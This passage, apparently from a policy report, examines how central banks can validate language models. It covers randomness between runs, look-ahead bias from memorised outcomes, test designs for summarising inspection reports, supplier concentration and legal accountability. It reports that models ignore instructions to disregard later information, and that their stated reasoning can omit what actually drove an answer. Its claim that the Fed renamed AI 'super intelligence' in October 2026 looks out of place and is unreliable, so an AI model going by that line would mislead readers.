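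A nowcasting model produces one number, which validators can compare with the official figure. The same language model may translate a letter, write code and rank a bank's weaknesses, and validators can infer little about one task from a good result on another. Accuracy can vary even within one task, such as recalling US statistics. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, recalled inflation and unemployment fairly accurately back to the Second World War but missed many of the short-term swings in GDP growth.

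Answers also vary between runs. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should nearly always choose the most likely word. Crane and colleagues compared pairs of answers to identical questions. The first 50 characters matched in only 42 per cent of pairs at zero and 22 per cent at the default setting of one. The GDP growth figures in the answers had a standard deviation of almost 0.8 percentage points between runs at either setting. Summaries can't be averaged, but averaging the growth figures from ten runs would reduce their standard deviation to about 0.25 percentage points.

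Finally, the supplier can change the model. Alam and colleagues note that updates may be staggered and automatic, so the model staff use in June may not be the one tested in March.

### How a model can "forecast" 2008

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, give an unusually clear example of look-ahead bias, in which a model's training data already includes the outcome it is asked to forecast. The two Bank of Russia economists gave Qwen3, a 2025 model, the US figures available in mid-August 2008, when inflation was 5.5 per cent, and asked it to forecast inflation a year ahead using no later information. The model predicted a substantial fall, and among its reasons was the "sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008". Oil had only just begun to fall, and nobody could have known how far it would go. The forecast would still score well in a test against the historical record.

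Most cases are harder to spot. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) describes a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might classify it as optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the crash might classify it as negative. If an economist scores thousands of such articles with the second model, the resulting index will seem to have predicted the crisis. Checking the articles' dates wouldn't reveal the problem, because the articles are from 2007 and the later information is in the model.

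A model can score well on past data by recalling the answers, even if it cannot forecast. Suppose a test asks whether growth was above or below average in each of 100 past quarters. A model with no forecasting ability recalls the answer for 80 of them and guesses the rest, so it gets about 90 right. A second model recalls nothing but has some forecasting skill, and gets 65 right. Based on these scores, the central bank would choose the first model, which would be right only about half the time on new quarters.

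Look-ahead bias distorts the tool's test results but not its current output, since no training text describes next quarter's inflation. The bias does harm when a central bank trusts the tool because of those distorted results.

### How large the effect is on economic data

Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for hourly inflation forecasts from May 2024 to June 2025, before the figures existed. They also asked it to "forecast" inflation for each month from January 2019 to April 2024 without using later information. They compared its nowcasts with the Cleveland Fed's.

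| Period | Squared error, as a multiple of the Cleveland Fed's | Model wrong about direction | Cleveland Fed wrong about direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2023 cutoff, asked afterwards | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| After the cutoff, asked afterwards | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The model looked reasonably competitive only in the months its training text covered. After the cutoff, it lacked the answers, but it also had no internet access and so lacked recent news, while the Cleveland Fed had fresh data. That difference may explain part of the decline. Giving the model search results made its forecasts move more but didn't reliably make them more accurate.

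The forecasts dated May 2021 are stronger evidence of a leak. Inflation had not exceeded 5 per cent in the previous ten years, yet 17.5 per cent of the model's forecasts for May 2022 were exactly 8.6 per cent, close to the actual figure of 8.5 per cent.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether an instruction could prevent this. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter was above 2.5 per cent. It was right for 97.6 per cent of quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent after, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after the model's real cutoff in October 2023, it was right only 40 per cent of the time. There were fewer than ten of these quarters, so the result doesn't show that the model is worse than random guessing, but a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

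Eliseev and Seleznev devised a test for the problem that doesn't require waiting for new data. They gave a model the same interest rate, growth and inflation figures twice, once with the real date and once with a date in 2030. Both prompts included an instruction to ignore all events starting three years before the real date. If the model followed this instruction, the date would add no information and the two sets of forecasts would match. They ran each version 100 times for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. The forecasts differed for all three models, Qwen3, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the differences were largest around the 2007–09 crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models usually described the start of a recession when the prompt had the real date, but focused more on the risk of inflation when it had a date in 2030.

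A model could also fail this test because it reacts to dates in some irrelevant way. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month of the invented date, but the gap between real and invented dates remained after Eliseev and Seleznev matched the months.

Newer models may be worse in this respect. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 from late 2025, on 477 forecasting questions about politics, business and other subjects. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The models did much better on questions whose answers predated their training cutoffs. Telling them to use only information from before 2023 closed 48 per cent of that gap.

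The questions could have become harder over time, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models had similar scores on questions too recent for either one's training text to cover.

The remaining gap was larger for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, than for other models. Yet almost 99 per cent of their written reasoning contained no forbidden information. A validator therefore can't conclude that a forecast didn't use information from the future just because the model's explanation contains none.

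### Does the bias matter when a model only reads text?

In November 2026, Arunkumar and colleagues tested forecasts that use the scores a language model gives to documents. They used Fed statements and minutes from 2000 to 2026 and seven open models released in 2024.

The researchers first gave each model only a date and asked whether US growth in that quarter was above 2 per cent. They scored how well each model ranked strong quarters above weak ones. Random guessing should score 0.5, but small models that could not have seen most of the outcomes scored up to 0.64 because their guesses happened to match periods of generally strong or weak growth. A validator who used 0.5 as the benchmark would mistake this coincidence for memory. Six of the seven modern models still did clearly better than a small model of this kind.

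It is less clear whether this memory improved forecasts. Using readings from models with possible hindsight changed the error of a GDP nowcast by only a few per cent. With just 50 usable quarters, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 to 13 per cent. The nowcast was also no better than an average of past growth, so there was little accuracy for memory to inflate. A central bank that wants to use a text score should check it for memory directly, because an accuracy test on GDP is too weak to rule it out.

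*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers one way to check whether a model's forecasts rely on memory of the outcome. It first measures how likely the model is to give an answer other than "unknown" when prompted with only a company's name and a date, which shows whether the model has a memory of the outcome. It then tests whether the forecasts depend on that measure, which shows whether the memory affects them. The evidence comes from companies, but a central bank could run the same test with countries and quarters.

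### Three remedies and their limits

The safest remedy is to test only on figures published after the model's cutoff. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models with web search to forecast sixteen US indicators before their release between December 2025 and May 2026. GPT-5 matched Bloomberg's survey of professional economists on a score that gives more weight to indicators that move share prices, but the survey and the Cleveland Fed both forecast consumer prices better than all four models. A test like this is much better evidence of ability than a historical one, and the results suggest that models from 2025 with access to current news are far more useful than GPT-4 Turbo was without it.

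The drawback is that a central bank would need about 150 monthly figures, or more than twelve years of data, to distinguish a model that predicts the direction of inflation correctly 60 per cent of the time from one that guesses. The supplier will have withdrawn the model long before that. Testing many indicators at once helps, but the gain is limited because they tend to move together. Web search creates a further risk in historical tests, because a model may find the figure it is supposed to predict. When Zhao and colleagues let the models keep forecasting after a release, the forecasts jumped to the published figure.

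A second remedy is to hide names and dates, but models can often work them out. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a furniture company's call with investors, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. Economic figures can also reveal the place and date. An interest rate of zero with inflation at 4.2 per cent and growth of 0.4 per cent fits the United States in spring 2021 and very few other occasions. Removing the figures as well would leave the model little to forecast from.

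The third remedy is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a family of such models, ChronoGPT, which now has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. To test forecasts of the 2008 crisis, a researcher would use the version whose training text ends in 2007. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the 1999 version failed to name the winner of any of five later US presidential elections, as intended. However, misdated articles can still let later information into the training text. The models are also small, at about 1.5 billion parameters, so a poor forecast from one of them may reflect its size. They are best used as a benchmark for detecting memory in a larger model, which is how Arunkumar and colleagues used them.

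All three remedies depend on what the central bank knows about the training text. *Large Language Models* (2024) sets out a statistical framework in which a test of predictions is valid only if its conclusion holds for every model consistent with what the researcher has established. If the model is closed and its cutoff is uncertain, the bank can use only recent or future data. Such data can be scarce. Kazinnik and Sinclair's test of their simulated FOMC had only 22 meetings after the cutoff.

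### Which central bank tasks are easier to test

Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. A bank's capital ratio in a 2019 report is the same whatever happened in 2020, so old documents are suitable for testing whether a model can find it. They are less suitable for testing whether a model can identify the most important risk in that report, because later events could influence the choice.

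**Classifying policy statements** falls in between. The best retrained model from BIS agreed with experts on 84 per cent of sentences from Fed statements, but that result is from 2024 and the model was small even then. The percentage is also hard to interpret alone. Suppose 60 per cent of sentences are neutral, 20 per cent favour higher rates and 20 per cent lower ones, and the model uses the labels in the same proportions. Labels assigned at random would agree with the experts 44 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

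kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.44) / 0.56, or 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Validators also need to know how well two experts agree with each other. If the experts' kappa is 0.75, the model's score is close to the best it could meaningfully achieve.

Summaries are harder to score because the same text can be summarised well in many ways. In *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, Araujo, Bruno and colleagues report on research at the Bank of Italy that compared AI-written summaries with human-written ones. Readers with more education and more experience of the bank's *Economic Bulletin* tended to prefer the human-written summaries. Such preferences are useful for deciding how to address the public, but they are a poor test of accuracy because a reader who hasn't seen the original can't tell what a summary leaves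 out.

Central banks can use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about internal documents. A search first supplies the model with relevant passages. Araujo and colleagues write that such a system draws its answers exclusively from the chosen documents. That is how it is meant to work, but the model can also draw on what it learned in training, and the research on look-ahead bias shows that instructions don't reliably prevent this. Validators can test for it by changing a figure in a document. If the document now gives a well-known bank's capital ratio as 11.3 per cent and the system answers with the published 14.1 per cent, it is not relying on the document.

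When a language model answers questions using passages found by a search, the central bank should test the search and the model separately. If the search finds the right passage for 90 per cent of questions and the model answers 95 per cent of those correctly, about 86 per cent of the answers will be right. A better language model could raise that to at most 90 per cent, so the central bank should improve the search first. Some test questions should have no answer in the documents, to check whether the system indicates this.

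### A test plan for summaries of inspection reports

Suppose a supervisor wants a language model to turn each 60-page inspection report into a one-page summary, which senior managers will use to decide which reports to read in full. A serious finding that the summary omits may go unread, while an invented one would waste time and could be unfair to the inspected bank.

The validators choose 100 past reports, including long ones, translated ones and some with no serious findings. The reports should be unpublished, so that they can't be in the model's training text. Two examiners independently list the findings that a good summary of each report must contain, and a third settles any differences. None of them should know what later happened to the bank, because an examiner who knows that a bank ran out of cash will put its funding problems at the top of the list. The lists take about 600 hours,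 at three hours per report for each of the two examiners, but the supervisor can reuse them for every later test.

Next, the team counts omissions and inventions. An invention is any statement in a summary that the report doesn't support. The results might look like this:

| | Checked | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious findings omitted | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Other findings omitted | 700 | 56 | 8% |
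| Invented statements | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |

If each of the 12 inventions is in a different summary, about one summary in eight contains one, even though the invention rate looks low. The true rate of serious omissions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. To be reasonably sure that it is below 1 per cent, the team would need to check about 300 serious findings and find no omissions. The team should also do the same count on examiners' own summaries, with the writers' names removed. If examiners omit 5 per cent of serious findings, a tool that omits 3 per cent may be an improvement.

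The team then runs each report through the model ten times. If the model omits 3 per cent of findings, it may miss different ones each time, in which case staff can catch most of them by comparing two summaries. It may also miss the same findings every time, and then a second run won't help. The team would have to find out what those findings have in common, such as being in a table or an appendix.

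The next check is whether the model's answer depends on the wording of the question. Arunkumar and colleagues asked each question in three ways and discarded the answer if the three versions conflicted. A supervisor could similarly ask the model for "a summary", "the main weaknesses" and "what the board should know". If a serious finding appears in only one or two of the answers, an examiner should look at the report. The team can also replace the bank's name with an invented one. If the summary becomes milder, the model was probably using the bank's reputation as well as the report.

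When the supplier releases a new version, the team repeats the whole validation before staff switch. It should keep part of the reference set hidden from the people who write the instructions, so that they can't tune the tool to pass. Suppose the new version omits five serious findings that the old one included, and includes two that the old one omitted. Total omissions rise from three to six, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the seven findings that changed would occur about 45 per cent of the time. The supervisor therefore can't conclude that the new version is worse, and has even less reason to assume it is better. Someone should read the five new omissions and decide whether they have a common cause.

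Suppliers may also change a model without announcing a new version. Running the same ten reports through it every week would reveal large changes, if the team compares error counts rather than exact wording, which varies even when the model hasn't changed.

The supervisor should set the pass marks before it sees any results. For example, the model might be required to omit no more than 2 per cent of serious findings and to invent no breaches of law. Passing would justify using the model for this task only.

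### Why relying on a few suppliers weakens validation

In the 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 423 of 615 respondents (69 per cent) used OpenAI's models. That total includes financial firms and AI vendors. Among central banks and other regulators, 48 per cent used OpenAI's models, 26 per cent used Microsoft's and 22 per cent used Google's, while 24 per cent used no such model. These figures may understate the concentration, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, the regulators' most common cloud provider.

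Concentration makes independent checking harder, because two teams that use the same model are likely to miss the same things. If a bank misses a weakness when it writes a report with a model's help, a supervisor who reads the report with the same model may miss it too. About 76 per cent of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models. If regulators and firms had chosen independently, both would use OpenAI's models in about 36 per cent of regulator-firm pairs. A supervisor could reduce this risk by checking a sample of summaries with another company's model, though models trained on similar text can still make similar mistakes.

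The other problem is that when a supplier retires a version, every authority that has validated it has to validate a replacement at about the same time. A contract could require, for example, six months' notice and access to both versions during that period. A small central bank may not have the bargaining power to get those terms, but a group of them might.

### Closed or open, cloud or in-house

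The supplier of a closed model keeps the parameters, and customers send their text to the supplier. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a central bank can keep one version for as long as it likes and rerun an old test years later. This solves the update problem but not the training data problem, since most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training text. All three models that failed the fake date test were open-weight.

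Where a model runs matters most for confidential data. Inspection reports can contain information that would start a bank run if it leaked. In the Cambridge survey, 46 per cent of regulators used no cloud provider, compared with 14 per cent of financial firms. A regulator that uses no cloud provider has to run a model on its own computers, which in practice means an open-weight one. Small models are the easiest to run this way, and Araujo and colleagues add that doing so reduces dependence on outside companies. The central bank then has to pay for the hardware, find staff who can maintain it, and take responsibility for fixing security flaws.

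An authority that runs an open model in-house may lose some accuracy, and the test plan shows how much. Suppose a closed model in the cloud omits 2 per cent of serious findings and an open one in-house omits 4 per cent. If the authority summarises 500 reports a year with one serious finding in each, the in-house model would miss about ten more a year. Examiners could catch some of those by reading the riskiest banks' reports in full, but nobody can undo a leak. An in-house model that passes the test is therefore the better choice for inspection reports, even if a closed one scores slightly higher. Published speeches and statistics are not confidential, so the authority should use the more accurate model for them.

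As a compromise, some authorities will prefer to run a closed model in a private part of the supplier's cloud, under a contract that forbids the supplier to keep or reuse the text. This lowers the risk of a leak, but the supplier still decides when the model changes, so the authority has to be ready to retest it at short notice.

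## Who answers for a decision that AI helped to shape?

The officials who make a decision answer for it, whatever software they used. A bank that objects to a supervisor's demand can ask for reasons, appeal and go to court. A household whose mortgage payments rise after an interest rate decision can do none of these, and has to rely on legislators, auditors and the press. In both cases, outsiders can find out how AI influenced the decision only if staff kept records.

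### Who is responsible inside a central bank?

The three lines of defence (users, risk managers and auditors) also determine who has to explain a mistake. According to the BIS, users own the risks from a tool's outputs. Suppose an examiner passes on an AI summary that reports a breach of law that never happened. The examiner answers for not checking it. The head of risk answers if the rules didn't require a check, and the chief auditor answers if nobody had checked for years whether staff followed the rules.

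This arrangement has two weak points. Risk managers help users decide whether a project is safe enough to start and then monitor it, so they may have to criticise their own advice. The governors or board members who make the final decision don't belong to any of the three lines but rely on all of them, often without seeing the original AI output.

BIS also lists ten actions for central banks that adopt AI. The table groups them by purpose.

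| Purpose | Actions | Question they help to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Put someone in charge | Set up an AI committee with members from different fields; define principles; write a framework and update existing guidance | Who allowed this use? |
| Know what is in use | Keep an inventory of AI tools; map the tools and the people they affect | Did AI play a part? |
| Find and fix problems | Assess risks and controls; monitor regularly; report anomalies and incidents | When did staff learn of the problem? |
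| Keep up with change | Train staff; review the framework regularly | Should staff have known better? |

An inventory of AI tools is the most basic safeguard, because nobody can monitor or audit a tool they don't know about. The BIS warns of "shadow AI", tools that staff use without telling the IT and security departments, and suggests looking for it in network traffic. That traffic would not show an examiner pasting a bank's letter into a public chatbot at home.

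Incident reports go to the AI committee, and BIS wants central banks to investigate the root cause. But none of the ten actions includes telling a supervised bank that a wrong output affected it. A supervisor could follow all ten and correct its model without telling the bank or withdrawing an unjustified demand.

### How many central banks have written rules?

Of the 60 central banks that responded to the Irving Fisher Committee's survey in late 2024, 32 per cent had no policy on the use of AI, 33 per cent were still writing one, and 30 per cent had one that only staff could read. Five per cent, or about three banks, had published theirs. More have probably written policies since, but outsiders can hold a central bank to its policy only if they can read it.

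Business areas developed most of the AI projects, and a central unit developed only 20 per cent. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this, because a small team close to the problem works faster and is less likely to spend money on something nobody needs. They also warn that the way such teams manage risk may not be properly supervised. At the time, 39 per cent of respondents had a central structure for governing AI and another 39 per cent had no structure at all. In advanced economies, 52 per cent of central banks had a coordinating function, compared with 28 per cent in emerging economies.

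It can also be unclear which department is responsible. In 41 per cent of the projects, the IT and statistics departments worked together with at least one other department. Suppose statisticians supply the data for a risk score, IT staff run the model and supervisors use the result. If the score is wrong, the supervisors can blame the model, the IT staff can blame the data, and the statisticians can say they never approved the data for this purpose. A central bank can prevent this with little effort by naming one person as the owner of each tool before anyone uses it.

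### What the Fed and the ECB disclose

The Federal Reserve Board must publish a list of its AI uses at least once a year, under a 2020 law and a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include tools that are in development, in trials, in regular use or retired, whether the agency built or bought them.

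The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance plan for OMB memorandum M-25-21* describes the process behind the list. Everyone who uses AI for the Board's work has to document that use and submit it to a central team, which checks whether the Board's policy allows it. The chief AI officer must approve any "high-impact" use, and software can detect and stop forbidden uses. The policy is on the Board's intranet, so the public can read only a description of it.

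The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists 38 individual uses of AI, with 16 in regular operation, 7 in trials and 15 in development. The division that supervises banks accounts for 21 of them. A separate table covers everyday tools and shows that between 1,001 and 5,000 people use AI to draft or summarise documents. The individual entries are numbered up to 56, so 18 numbers are missing. Some of the missing entries may be projects that have ended and others may be exempt from publication, but the list includes no retired uses.

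None of the 38 uses counts as high-impact, so the section on risk management is blank. Yet one model, in regular use since October 2023, sorts community banks by risk so the Fed can adjust how intensively it examines them. Another, in trials since 2019, sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk.

The Board's test can leave such models outside the high-impact category. Reviewers first ask whether a use is more than an experiment and could therefore serve as "the principal basis for a decision or action". They then compare it with OMB's list of sensitive purposes and its definition of high impact. The impact assessment that follows covers harm to civil rights, civil liberties, safety and privacy, which are mostly harms to people. A model that helps decide how many examiners visit a bank can cost that bank a lot of money without meeting this definition. The Board may be applying the test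 correctly, but the public learns nothing about how well an excluded model works.

The inventory also complicates Governor Lisa Cook's statement that the FOMC does not use AI to develop or set policy. It lists a machine learning model that the Board's Division of Monetary Affairs has used since September 2019 to estimate the probability of an economic event in the next twelve months. Cook's statement and the entry can both be true if the estimate never reaches the committee, or if she meant only newer kinds of AI, but outsiders can't tell which from one line. The inventory covers the Board and the work it delegates to the Reserve Banks, such as supervision, so it appears to exclude briefings that a Reserve Bank prepares for its own president.

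On 30 October 2026 the Federal Reserve Board, like the OCC, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website. It also changed its chief AI officer's title to Chief Super Intelligence Officer. Anyone comparing editions of the list will therefore have to look under both names.

The ECB describes its main supervisory tools in articles, speeches and annual reports. These explain a tool like Athena much better than an entry in the Fed's inventory would. But the ECB chooses which tools to describe, and EU law has no general requirement to list them all. A yearly list also shows outsiders which tools have disappeared.

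### Who can question them?

The Fed chair testifies to Congress at least twice a year, and Congress can change the Fed's powers with an ordinary law. The ECB's president appears before the European Parliament's economic committee four times a year, and the head of its Supervisory Board also attends hearings. Members of the Parliament can send written questions, and the ECB publishes its answers. But they can't change the ECB's mandate, because every EU country would have to ratify a new treaty. The ECB therefore risks little beyond its reputation if it answers poorly.

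Legislators could ask a central bank which AI outputs were in the papers for its last decision, who checked them, and what that person changed. They would learn more from this than from asking whether the bank uses AI, since nearly all central banks do. If the governor couldn't answer, that would reveal a problem, even if the decision was right.

Inspectors and auditors can look at the documents themselves. The Fed's Office of Inspector General investigates the Board from inside. Its *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025) included AI for the first time, in ninth place out of ten. The inspectors noted that the Board had no formal overall plan for investing in AI, and that most of its AI work so far was research and testing with public data. They also described a culture of consensus that makes it hard to manage risks across the institution. The office does publish unwelcome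 findings. In 2026 it concluded that the Board's information security programme was no longer effective, according to American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*.

In a May 2025 report on AI in finance, the Government Accountability Office found that the Fed and the securities regulator had the most activities using AI at the end of 2024. None of the regulators used generative AI to supervise firms or markets at that time. All the regulators that used AI said they combined its outputs with other information and never let it decide alone. For example, the credit union regulator has a model that predicts whether a credit union will fall below its minimum capital, and examiners weigh the prediction against other evidence before they act.

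The regulators' officials gave these assurances, and GAO did not report testing how much weight examiners give to a prediction. GAO's only recommendation to an agency was about the credit union regulator's guidance on models that credit unions use.

US law also limits GAO, which cannot audit the Fed's deliberations, decisions or actions on monetary policy. It could investigate a model that ranks banks, but probably not one that shapes the inflation forecast for the FOMC. Similarly, the European Court of Auditors can examine how efficiently the ECB runs its operations, including supervision, but has no power to judge monetary policy.

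### A bank can appeal, but a borrower can't

Before the ECB makes a supervisory decision, it normally has to let the bank concerned comment on the facts and objections behind it, usually within two weeks. It must then give reasons for the decision, and courts enforce this duty. In 2020 the EU's General Court partly annulled decisions that had fined Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries a total of €4.8 million, because the ECB hadn't adequately explained how it set the amounts. Saying that a model gave the bank a high score would be an even weaker explanation.

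A bank that disagrees with an ECB decision has one month to ask the Administrative Board of Review to examine it. The review board gives an opinion within two months. The opinion isn't binding, but the Supervisory Board has to reconsider the case. The bank can also go to the General Court and then, on points of law, to the Court of Justice. The bank usually has to comply with the decision in the meantime.

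Judges check the facts, the procedure and the reasoning, but they leave complex economic judgements to the ECB. In 2023 the Court of Justice overturned a ruling in favour of the French bank Crédit Lyonnais because the lower court had replaced the ECB's assessment of risk with its own. A bank that suspects an AI error would therefore have a better chance of persuading judges by pointing to wrong data or a missing check than by arguing that a different model is better.

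In the United States, a bank can appeal an examiner's finding to a panel inside the Fed, and can challenge a formal order in court. Under a 1943 Supreme Court ruling, judges assess an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. If an AI model helped to shape a demand, the Fed couldn't defend that demand with an explanation that staff worked out only after the bank sued.

| | Demand on a bank | Interest rate decision |
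|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | One firm | Everyone who borrows or saves |
| Chance to comment first | Usually | No |
| Reasons | Specific to the bank | A public statement and a record of the discussion |
| Appeal | Internal review, then courts | Practically none |
| Outside auditors | Can examine the process | Can't judge the policy |

Courts have long refused to review interest rates. In 1929 a US appeals court said it would be "an unthinkable burden" on a banking system if judges could review its discount rates. This refusal makes sense, because if a court suspended a rate increase for two years while it heard the case, borrowers and lenders could not safely agree on loans in the meantime.

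Critics have challenged the ECB's bond purchases through national courts. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the ECB hadn't shown that it had properly weighed the side effects of one programme. The ECB responded by supplying documents that explained its reasoning more fully, but it didn't change the policy.

US law requires the Fed to record the votes and reasons for the FOMC's policy actions and report them to Congress. An AI forecast that persuaded a member could be part of those reasons. If nobody records the forecast's role, the transcript published five years later will show only the member's conclusion.

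### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act applies to EU institutions, including the ECB, when they develop or use AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who already oversees how these institutions handle personal data, enforces the Act for them and can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for most other breaches. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027 or later.

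The high-risk category covers software that screens job applicants or assesses whether a person is creditworthy, but not software that assesses whether a bank is sound. The ECB could therefore face strict requirements for a tool that sorts internship applications and none for a model that picks banks for inspection. US rules have the same gap, because both sets mainly protect people. Heimdall, which helps the ECB assess proposed board members, is harder to classify because it processes information about people who want a job, but the bank, not the ECB, does the hiring.

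Central banks, like other institutions, must also disclose that AI generated a text meant to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The ECB could therefore publish an AI-drafted press release without a label, provided someone has reviewed it and a named official takes responsibility for it.

### Should accountability follow AI's influence?

Mustacchi argues that accountability should start well before the final decision. She thinks an algorithm that sorts millions of data points matters less than one that produces forecasts, scenarios or recommendations that policymakers rely on, because the second kind can influence which risks they consider. Officials then remain formally responsible for a judgement whose origins they may be unable to reconstruct. She thinks central bank independence makes this worse, because a bank owes the public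 an explanation in return for its wide discretion.

Her solution is traceability. Whenever AI plays a material role in an analysis, the central bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. She doesn't ask central banks to publish every output.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, which had argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions. A bank couldn't use the ruling against a supervisor, because it concerns data protection, which covers people and not companies. But EU institutions are subject to a very similar rule,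 and a rejected board candidate might try to invoke it if supervisors had simply followed an AI assessment.

Central banks have never been able to trace every human influence on their decisions. An economist's hunch can pass through three memos and end up in a governor's speech without anyone recording where it came from. Demanding more of AI may therefore seem unfair, but there are two reasons to do so. Software can save its inputs and outputs automatically and at little cost, which is impossible for a hunch. The economist can also answer questions a year later, while a language model asked why it wrote a sentence will produce a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the real cause.

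It is harder to decide what "material" means. If the test is whether AI was the main basis for a decision, as in the US rules, hardly anything will qualify, because officials always consider other information. If any influence counts, even a spelling correction would need to be documented. A workable test might be whether an AI output changes whom the authority examines or appears in the papers for a decision. The Fed's ranking of community banks would qualify, as would the ECB's inflation forest when staff use it to adjust a projection, but an AI transcript of a routine meeting would not.

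### What would better records cost?

If AI produces 1,000 assessments a week and staff spend five minutes documenting each, the records take 83 hours of staff time. But perhaps only 20 of these assessments lead to an inspection or a demand. Staff could spend two hours carefully documenting each of those, or 40 hours in total, and software can save the other assessments automatically in case someone needs them later.

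Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because a leaked file on a weak bank could start a run. The inspector general's finding on information security shows that this risk is real. Central banks can restrict access and delay publication, as the Fed does with its transcripts, but they still have to protect every extra copy.

Banks could also use the records to game a model, because a bank that appeals may learn from its file which figures raised its score. To limit this, a judge could examine the supervisor's model with help from an independent expert and tell the bank only what it needs to defend itself. This would resemble the procedure in a 2025 case about an Austrian credit-scoring company, in which the Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the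 other side may see.

The last danger is that people stop writing things down. An examiner who knows that lawyers may read every comment might write "reviewed, no issues" and voice any doubts only in conversation. The FOMC provides some evidence on how officials react. Until 1993 most members didn't know that the Fed kept word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared, but they also became more likely to conform. The researchers found that, on balance, the better preparation mattered more.

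That result is reassuring, although an examiner who writes notes can avoid leaving a record, unlike committee members who speak at a recorded meeting. A central bank could reduce the temptation to leave doubts out of the notes by promising not to punish staff for a doubt that turns out to be wrong. It could also require a short answer to a specific question, such as "Which figure did you check against the original?", because staff can't answer that with an empty phrase.

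### A wrong risk score, step by step

Suppose a euro area bank has lent €20 billion, of which €800 million, or 4 per cent, is bad debt. After a merger it starts to report renegotiated loans in a new column, and the supervisor's software counts the €800 million twice, which raises the bad debt figure in the model to 8 per cent. If the bank has three points of spare capital, the simple early warning formula used earlier gives it a 15.4 per cent probability of getting into trouble. With the correct figure, the probability would be 3.6 per cent, below the 4.8 per cent that triggers an inspection.

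Inspectors visit, open 40 loan files and find weaknesses in six. A language model summarises their report and puts the 8 per cent figure in the first line. A manager checks the summary against the report, and a lawyer checks the draft decision against the summary. Nobody compares the figure with what the bank filed. The supervisor proposes to raise the bank's capital requirement by one percentage point. The bank has €15 billion of risk-weighted assets, so the requirement would rise by €150 million. If capital costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowing, the increase would cost it €12 million a year.

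The bank now has two weeks to comment. If the draft mentions bad loans of 8 per cent, the bank's finance department will spot the mistake within an hour. But if it cites only "elevated credit risk compared with similar banks", the bank can object but can't show what is wrong. Giving a specific reason at this stage would save both sides a court case and take the supervisor almost no extra work.

Suppose the draft is vague and the decision goes ahead. In court, the supervisor argues that the six weak files justify the demand anyway. The judges then need to know how much the wrong figure mattered.

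| Record | What it would show in this case |
|---|---|
| The data the model used, with source and date | The same €800 million appears in two columns |
| The version of the model and its threshold | The correct figure gives 3.6 per cent, so the model would not have flagged the bank |
| The AI summary exactly as staff saw it | Decision-makers read "8 per cent" first and the six files last |
| Reviewers' notes and changes | Nobody checked the figure against the bank's filing |
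| The validation report | Validators had warned that mergers could disrupt the data |
| Evidence collected without AI | Six weak files out of 40 |
| The approval, with a name and reasons | Which official accepted the figure, and whether the demand depended on it |

The supervisor has to save the summary itself, because a second run could produce a different one. It also needs to keep the old version of the model. If staff corrected the model and deleted the old version, they could show that the bank's score is fine today, but not what it was when they made the demand.

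With these records, the court would probably annul the decision if the bad loans were the main reason for it. The supervisor could then decide again and might set a smaller requirement based on the six files. Without the records, the court might still annul the decision because the supervisor gave inadequate reasons, but nobody would learn that the software counts some loans twice, and the same error could affect other merged banks.

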